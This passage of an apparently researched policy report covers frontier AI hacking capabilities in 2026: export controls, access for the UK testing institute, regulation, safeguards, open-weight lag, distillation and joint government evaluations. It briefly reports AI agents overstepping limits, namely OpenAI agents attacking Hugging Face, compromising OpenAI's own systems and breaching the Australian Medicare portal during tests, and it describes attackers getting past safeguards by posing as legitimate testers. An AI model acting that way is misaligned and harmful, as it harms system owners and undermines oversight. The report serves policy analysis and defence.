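On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires when the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same skills, and whether Anthropic had first been given a chance to fix the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export control chief, answered part of this at a hearing in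 July, where he said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to set aside the letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government soon lifted the controls, but that did not settle whether it had the power to impose them.

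### How the controls ended

The government relaxed its position in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable.

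On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records the same date. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

Neither step gave other developers much guidance. Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, and the first letter mentioned the company's promise to work on protocols and standards. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. A company that wanted to avoid the same treatment could learn from this that it should answer officials quickly, but not how well its model had to resist jailbreaks.

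The episode probably also made voluntary requests harder to refuse. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It called this a "short-term step". The developer could have refused, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best models. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it was probably OpenAI, since Axios reports that OpenAI had just been through government reviews that it called unsustainable.

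### Access for allied governments

The June letter made no general exception for allies, though an allied government could in principle have obtained a licence. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff still counted as foreign persons. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities and created uncertainty among them. From 30 June, European and Asian governments could use Fable 5 again like any other customer. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on security work, remained limited to approved partners.

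Foreign access narrowed again with the next model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. ITPro reports that similar American bodies did receive the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US" had access at release. British officials quoted by the *Financial Times* suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

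Later that month, the restriction clearly came from the government. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

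The administration wanted to make sure that American models were secure before it shared them with partners. This is partly reasonable, because testers often receive a version without safeguards, and each extra copy or connection must also be protected. But a senior official gave Politico a simpler reason, that "they're American companies", and added that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, which is consistent with the official's claim if American agencies had finished with Astra first. In that case, the policy delays British testing without preventing it. The delay can still be serious if the company releases the model before AISI can test it.

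The administration reversed its decision in October. *The Telegraph* reported the change on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, and Reuters repeated its report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the agreement would last, he said a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

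The agreement has worked at least once, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before OpenAI launched it. Access to one OpenAI model doesn't show whether Anthropic will share the next model in its Mythos line.

The reversal was also a concession to Britain alone. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, but the October announcement did not mention them. These governments can buy the public versions, ask the companies for more, or read what AISI publishes, but none of these options is as good as testing a model on their own systems before attackers can use it.

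### What the law requires

| Authority | Testing before release | Power to stop a release | Reports of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers must test their own models | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Required |
| US federal government | Voluntary | No law made for the purpose, but it used export controls in June | Officials call it a duty, without stated penalties |
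| California | Developers must publish their own assessments | None | Within 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | None | Within 72 hours |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | None | Planned |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which includes all the leading models. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The Commission can examine models directly and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

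The Act describes the duties only in general terms, so a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. It lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that developers must always assess. The others are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code must define in advance how much risk they would accept, and must send the Commission a report on each model. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

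These powers apply to models on the European market. The Commission can use them to restrict a dangerous model, but it can't make an American company sell its models to Europeans. The AI Act therefore didn't help European governments in June or September, when their problem was getting access.

**California, New York and Illinois** have passed their own laws. California's, which has been in force the longest (since January 2026), requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

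That definition misses most of what happened in 2025 and 2026. People made the important decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign, so it probably would not have counted even if the damage had been enormous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them, but the damage was far less than $1 billion. The law still has some effect on ordinary cyber risk, because a company that publishes a safety policy must follow it or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislators amended their law before it took effect to bring it closer to California's, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

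The federal government has preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models' skills, including in cybersecurity, and to keep the models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. They also promised that an internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent board committee would oversee the results.

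The outside auditor is the most useful of the four, because developers otherwise mostly assess themselves. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, the tests. The accord also doesn't set a capability level at which a company should hold a model back.

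AI companies may become legally required to report security incidents. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The announcement included no penalties or way of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. About a week later the group's head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example, he cited a harmless incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. President Trump announced the group on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of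 AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), so its recommendations are due by the beginning of February 2027.

In Britain, AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for early access to models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this. The planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill cover incident reporting, which happens too late to replace testing. Until the law changes, they suggest that AISI make itself useful in ways that don't depend on early access, such as helping British testing companies grow and researching how to verify and trace what agents do. Evaluators in the United States already use AISI's testing software, Inspect.

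A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would work well against a reluctant company, but less well if the US government again asked companies to hold a model back. Companies would then face conflicting demands, and the easiest way to meet both would be to release the model in Britain later than everywhere else.

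## Can these capabilities be kept out of attackers' hands?

An attacker who wants a strong model can rent one from its developer and try to get past the safeguards, download an open-weight model, or copy or steal one. Downloading is the easiest, but the best open-weight models are several months behind the best hosted ones.

### Safeguards on hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse harmful requests and can also use classifiers, separate programs that block any input or output that looks like an attack. The developer can also check users' identities and close accounts that show a pattern of abuse.

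These measures work better together. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same chance of success, an attacker would get help from Astra about once in 12 tries, and from Sol about twice in five. Each of the 11 or so refusals before Astra helped would also give OpenAI a chance to notice the attacker and close the account. This calculation overstates Astra's protection if a jailbreak that works once keeps working, because the attacker then needs only one success. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks that testers found earlier, and has trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk.

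Harmful and harmless security requests often look the same. A company's own tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and the model can't check that. The GTG-1002 attackers exploited this by claiming to be doing legitimate testing.

Even a good classifier will therefore stop many innocent people. As a hypothetical example, suppose one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 95 malicious ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the flagged requests would be legitimate. A looser classifier would drive away fewer defenders but miss more attacks. Developers can partly avoid this trade-off by relaxing the limits for people they have vetted, but an attacker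 may be using a vetted customer's account. Attackers in the autumn campaigns were already stealing keys for commercial AI services.

Government testers don't regard safeguards as secure against a determined expert. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, though some systems took much longer than others. AISI still lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between the Zero Energy result and a real attack. Mathur quotes that passage but doubts that these barriers would stop an attack. They probably do stop many less skilled attackers, and a skilled attacker has to start again whenever the developer fixes a weakness.

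### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a company publishes a model's weights, refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that remains, and users can often undo it. The danger depends on how capable the open-weight models are.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, examined two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It used this subset so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It also ran the models on its cyber ranges, including ten attempts at The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens each.

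AISI measured the lag by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

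The headline range for the lag fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when it came out, so V4-Pro lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on that test. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track during long tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

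Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI still completed its evaluation. The open-weight models were also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts are little help on a task V4-Pro can never finish, but they are very useful for trying thousands of neglected systems, as attackers did with ARTEX.

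A separate estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, so it doesn't suggest that the gap is still closing.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, including one with the British institute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July. The gap let governments test the model before anyone could download the weights, though they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing them.

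The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Models get credit for each stage they reach in turning a flaw into an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. At the most serious stage, the attacker can make the target run any code they choose. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, but the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

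Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

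These results give different estimates of the lag. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 did so about three months later. But Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is closest to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a model from February, which implies a lag of about five months. The average is more reliable, because one success in ten attempts could easily have been luck.

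### When an open-weight model might match Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Adding each published estimate of how far open-weight models lag to that date gives a rough forecast of when one will be as good at hacking as Astra.

| Estimate | Lag | Date for an open-weight model like Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | March to July 2027 |
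| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |
| Barry | 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 |
| Peter Haigh of the NCSC, December 2026 | 4 to 6 months | January to March 2027 |

Help Net Security quotes Haigh's own, less precise forecast that such capabilities "will likely become available in open models during 2027". This forecast is more sensible because it could still hold if the lag grew by several months.

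The lag could well grow. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By the same calculation, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November. Kimi K3 came out just before that period and was still well short, with 17 steps compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Testing the newest open-weight models on The Last Ones would show whether the forecast held for Mythos Preview, and so whether to trust it for Astra.

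The forecast also assumes that companies will keep publishing the weights of their best models. They may stop for commercial reasons or because their governments object. An open-weight model could also match Astra on short tasks well before it could complete Zero Energy, just as GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models on narrow tasks than on cyber ranges. Theft or a breakthrough by an open-weight developer could shorten the lag.

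### Copying by distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the three agencies accept this as a legitimate research technique. Companies use it, for example, to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

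On 8 September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and platforms. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) says the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

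The White House had made a similar accusation in April, without naming companies. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already complained about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Chinese Embassy rejected the April accusation as baseless, according to Particle News.

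American developers can see the requests sent to their systems, so they are well placed to detect copying, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. Even if the copying happened as described, it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the Chinese models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy. If that is right, the Chinese models' lag should grow once American developers get better at blocking distillation. If the lag stays the same, the Chinese companies probably depended less on copying than the agencies believe.

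Distillation may also transfer hacking skill less well than other skills, because the copy learns from the original model's answers and a well-protected model refuses many requests to write exploits. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on ExploitBench. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have had less computing power or paid less attention to exploits. Safeguards can't stop the copying of general programming skill, which is also useful for hacking, without making the model useless to programmers.

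### Theft of the weights

A stolen model is more dangerous than a distilled one because the thief gets the original, without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. Someone who stole Astra's weights would have its capabilities without a lag. They would still need expensive computers to run the model, so the most likely thief is a state or a group with state support. A state would probably keep the model to itself, which would limit the number of attackers who could use it.

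A developer can guard a model's weights more easily than its answers, because it has to send answers to customers but can keep the weights on a few machines, restrict which employees can reach them and limit how much data can leave. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up one terabyte and the machines can send out only one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. Such limits are less useful against a trusted employee who can change them. The models themselves can also be a threat. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own research systems.

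### Open models in defence

Open-weight models help defenders for some of the same reasons they help attackers. A ministry can run one on its own computers to search secret code without sending it to a foreign company. No developer or government can switch the model off, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June. AISI also uses open-weight models in its safety research.

Some of these models are good at defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test in which the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in web applications and gave seven models the same leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once in three runs. Each simulated system had 14 flaws, so the difference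 between 93% and 86% is one flaw. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85.

Those costs leave out parts of a full scan, and the test did not include Astra. DeepSeek's model also strayed from its assigned lead more often than the others, in at least 4.5% of cases. This may not matter to an attacker, but a defender could end up testing someone else's system.

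The argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can undo a release. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it and pass it on. AISI thinks that a combination of measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

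Restricting the publication of a model's weights would achieve little if the model is no better at hacking than those already available to download. An American ban would also not have stopped the release of GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which all come from China, and it would leave defenders who need an open model more dependent on Chinese ones. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model like Astra, which is far ahead of the open-weight models. Its developer can give defenders hosted access while they prepare, and publish the weights later if the risk turns out to be small.

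### What a delay of some months is worth

Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by fewer months, but they may not be much closer in skill. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The comparison is rough because AISI's figures are successive estimates of one trend, not measurements of two separate periods. But it suggests that defenders with the best models have kept their lead in skill, though they have less time to use it before open-weight models reach the same level.

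In four to seven months, an organisation can install most available patches, take unnecessary systems off the internet and rehearse for an attack. That is not enough time to replace an old hospital system, nor was it enough for Anthropic to report most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software. The delay therefore most helps organisations that maintain their own software and can use a frontier model to check it, and they get another head start with each new frontier model as long as they keep their access. A small clinic benefits only if its suppliers use the time well.

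The delay does not prevent attacks that don't need a frontier model, such as most of those in autumn 2026. An organisation with default passwords is already exposed to attackers using the open-weight models of 2026. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. If the forecast for Astra is right, an assessment written in December 2026 that assumes only well-funded attackers have such a model could be out of date by the spring.

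## How do allied governments work together on the threat?

Allied governments cooperate most openly on material that would do little harm if an enemy read it. Their cyber defence agencies publish security advice together, and a ten-member network compares ways of testing AI models. Governments share the results of those tests with fewer partners and guard intelligence about attackers most closely.

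| What they share | Main arrangement | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advice | Joint publications | 18 countries in 2023, the Five Eyes in 2026 | Statement of 22 June 2026 |
| Test methods | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the European Union | Exercise on AI agents, 2025 |
| Test results | Agreements between two institutes | UK and US, UK and Australia, Australia and Canada | UK and US assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026 |
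| Threat intelligence and early warning | Intelligence partnerships and cyber response teams | The Five Eyes, EU bodies and member states | Warning about ARTEX to EU bodies, November 2026 |

### Public advice

In November 2023, the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 16 other countries, including Chile, Germany, Japan and Nigeria. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Their main focus was still protecting these systems from attackers, for example by guarding a model's weights and checking components from suppliers, rather than defending against attackers who use AI.

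By 2026 the agencies were also worried about what AI agents might do. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) introduces joint guidance issued on 1 May by six agencies from the Five Eyes countries, including both CISA and the NSA from the United States. The guidance covers attacks on agents, flaws in them and harm from their own behaviour. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) summarises the advice as building in security controls from the start and giving agents low-risk tasks before more important ones. The guidance was meant for developers as well as users, but it was voluntary. Seven weeks after it was issued, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal during an internal test.

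The Five Eyes agencies turned to attackers on 22 June, in a three-page statement addressed to company boards and executives. In Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked organisations to do five things:

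- Cut unnecessary access to systems and connections to the outside.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer get support.
- Limit who can reach critical systems, and check users' identities properly.
- Rehearse for a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also urged defenders to use AI, and acknowledged that the five actions were not new.

The statement contains no data, cases or test results to support the claim about months. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) put the statement in the context of Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding software flaws. The agencies could have cited AISI's public finding that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated intrusion. They may also have had classified evidence, but a company director deciding whether to spend money on security had to accept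 the claim on trust.

The Five Eyes agencies' forecast for the coming months was about how good AI models would become, not when attacks using them would begin. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) places such attacks in the future, but the agencies wrote that adversaries were already using AI, and Anthropic had reported the GTG-1002 campaign seven months earlier. The forecast has held up well so far. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could complete the Zero Energy range, which AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do. The autumn's ARTEX attacks are weaker evidence, because they mostly relied on cheap models and old weaknesses.

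Joint advice tends to be vaguer than national advice. In June the agencies asked for faster patching without giving a deadline, whereas in December the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Six agency heads must sign a joint text that suits five countries, so it will probably leave out anything one of them objects to. Still, a company with offices in Sydney, Toronto and London gets the same instructions in each city, and security staff who have been asking for money can show their board that five governments agree with them.

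In autumn 2025 the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, issued a statement on how AI could help people attack or defend banks. The group listed questions for financial firms to consider and said it was not setting regulatory expectations.

### The network of testing institutes

To agree on how dangerous a particular model is, governments need comparable tests, which they develop mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, following a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul that May. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST, the American institute was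 the first chair, and the members planned to work on safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information more widely.

The Network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but this does not explain why the Network dropped the word "safety". *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treats the removal as part of a trend. The British and American institutes had both dropped the word earlier that year. The new name was probably easier for the US government to support, and it describes the work fairly well, since the Network compares measurements and does not decide how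 safe a model has to be.

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on. The list, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, includes stating what a test is for before running it, reporting uncertainty, checking the records of what a model did, and describing methods well enough for others to repeat them. The last is awkward for hacking tests, because their details are often best kept secret, and the members left open what to share.

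UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a later proposal from the Canadian institute. It says evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. This protects the tests, but outsiders who can check the reasoning in a report still can't repeat the result. Allied institutes could exchange the withheld material in confidence so that they can repeat each other's results.

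The Network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators, including private companies, and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep records. The Network plans to follow it with guidance on agents, which matter most for cyber attacks.

### The joint exercise on agents

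The Network had already tested agents together in 2025, in its third joint exercise. It published the results that July at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Britain led the part on hacking and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the tests. The United States was not a participant, although the software for one set of problems came from CAISI.

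The exercise was meant to find out how much a test's result depends on its set-up. If two institutes give the same model different instructions or token budgets, they may get different scores and draw different conclusions about the danger. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the testers ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two public collections of capture-the-flag problems, InterCode and the harder Cybench. Each model normally had ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one condition at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

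*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of problems made the largest difference to the models' success rates. In the baseline runs for comparing instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Model F's rates on the same two sets were 56.5% and 8.2%. A government that saw only the InterCode figures would think the models were far better hackers than a government that saw only the Cybench figures would.

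Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success overall, because the models found other ways to work. For instance, without the tool for running Python programs, they ran the programs from the command line. On InterCode, this increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

Doubling the exercise's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Model E used up its budget on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but it was mostly repeating unproductive approaches. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might benefit from larger budgets, and AISI later found that progress on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens. An institute that kept the 2.5-million limit would therefore have underestimated the models of 2026.

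The exercise also showed why one attempt per task isn't enough. On 57% of the InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the same was true of Model E on 49%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider reporting how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts.

The testers' simulated machines had faults, which the models ran into on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. This may have made the scores too low, although the tasks were still solvable and a better model might have worked around the faults.

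The report also appears to mix up two models' results. In its detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was hardly affected, but the summary of findings and AISI's web page have them the other way round. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right, because two separate calculations in it agree. The mistake could mislead anyone who relies on the summary for either model, but it doesn't affect the general advice to find suitable settings for each model before testing it.

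The benefit of a large membership is easier to see in the other part of the exercise, which Singapore led and which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested agents in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and had native speakers check the results. Canadian researchers found that both models were less safe on fraud tasks in Farsi than in English, but harder to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text. They thought this was because the models were worse at following those instructions, and expected the protection to disappear as the models' Farsi improved. One institute working alone could easily have missed this, or mistaken the models' weakness in Farsi for safety.

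### Sharing test results

Comparing methods on open-weight models is fairly easy because every member can run the models. Results on unreleased models are more sensitive because they can reveal a company's secrets and help attackers choose which model to target.

Britain and the United States were the first to test such models together. In April 2024 they agreed that their institutes would cooperate, and by the end of the year the two institutes had published joint assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies had given the institutes access before release. On a set of 40 public hacking problems, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%, a difference of four problems, which is too few to show much. The main achievement was that two governments had tested a company's unreleased model and agreed on what to publish about it.

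The two institutes cooperated again in July 2026 on the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they could test without an American company's permission.

Britain made a similar agreement with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The two countries' institutes will share what they learn about frontier models, including their use in cyber attacks, and may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research and support for the Network. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so most of the knowledge presumably came from Britain at first. Australia has also agreed with Canada to exchange information on methods and evaluations.

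Under these agreements, an institute can share only what it knows. Less than four weeks after the Canberra meeting, the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, and neither institute could have warned Australia because OpenAI had not noticed. Staff exchanges may be the most useful part of the agreement in the long run. Someone reading a published score can't tell how the testers prepared the model or which failures they attributed to a broken machine, but a colleague who has worked on the test can explain both.

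### Threat intelligence and early warning

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as the internet addresses they use, the organisations they have targeted and the state that may be behind them. Agencies share it under rules about who may pass it on. Cyber response teams commonly mark a report with a colour, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). Intelligence agencies are stricter, and a partner normally needs the supplying agency's approval before giving a secret to anyone else.

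The Five Eyes have the closest arrangement of this kind. In their June statement, the agency heads called their cyber partnership "deep and transparent", though outsiders can't check what they share. Some of it becomes public in joint advisories. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published technical traces of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had broken into telecommunications networks around the world. The advisory shows that a group much larger than the Five Eyes can agree on a detailed technical document, but it came about a year after the first public reports of the break-ins.

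Early warning has to be faster and can be less detailed. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in the year covered by its October 2026 report, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The directorate called AI the "defining force" in that year's threat. The number of warnings is poor evidence of AI's role, because it also rises when an agency gets better at spotting attacks. The directorate also listed the unintended actions of agents and model tests as a new threat, only weeks after learning of the Medicare breach.

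The Straits Times reports that in late October, governments and companies were rushing to fix critical flaws in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Someone had found the vulnerability with an OpenAI model. A public fix also gives early warning to countries that belong to no alliance, but attackers can use it to work out where the flaw is. Governments can reduce that risk by telling the owners of critical systems first, which is one reason they want trusted channels.

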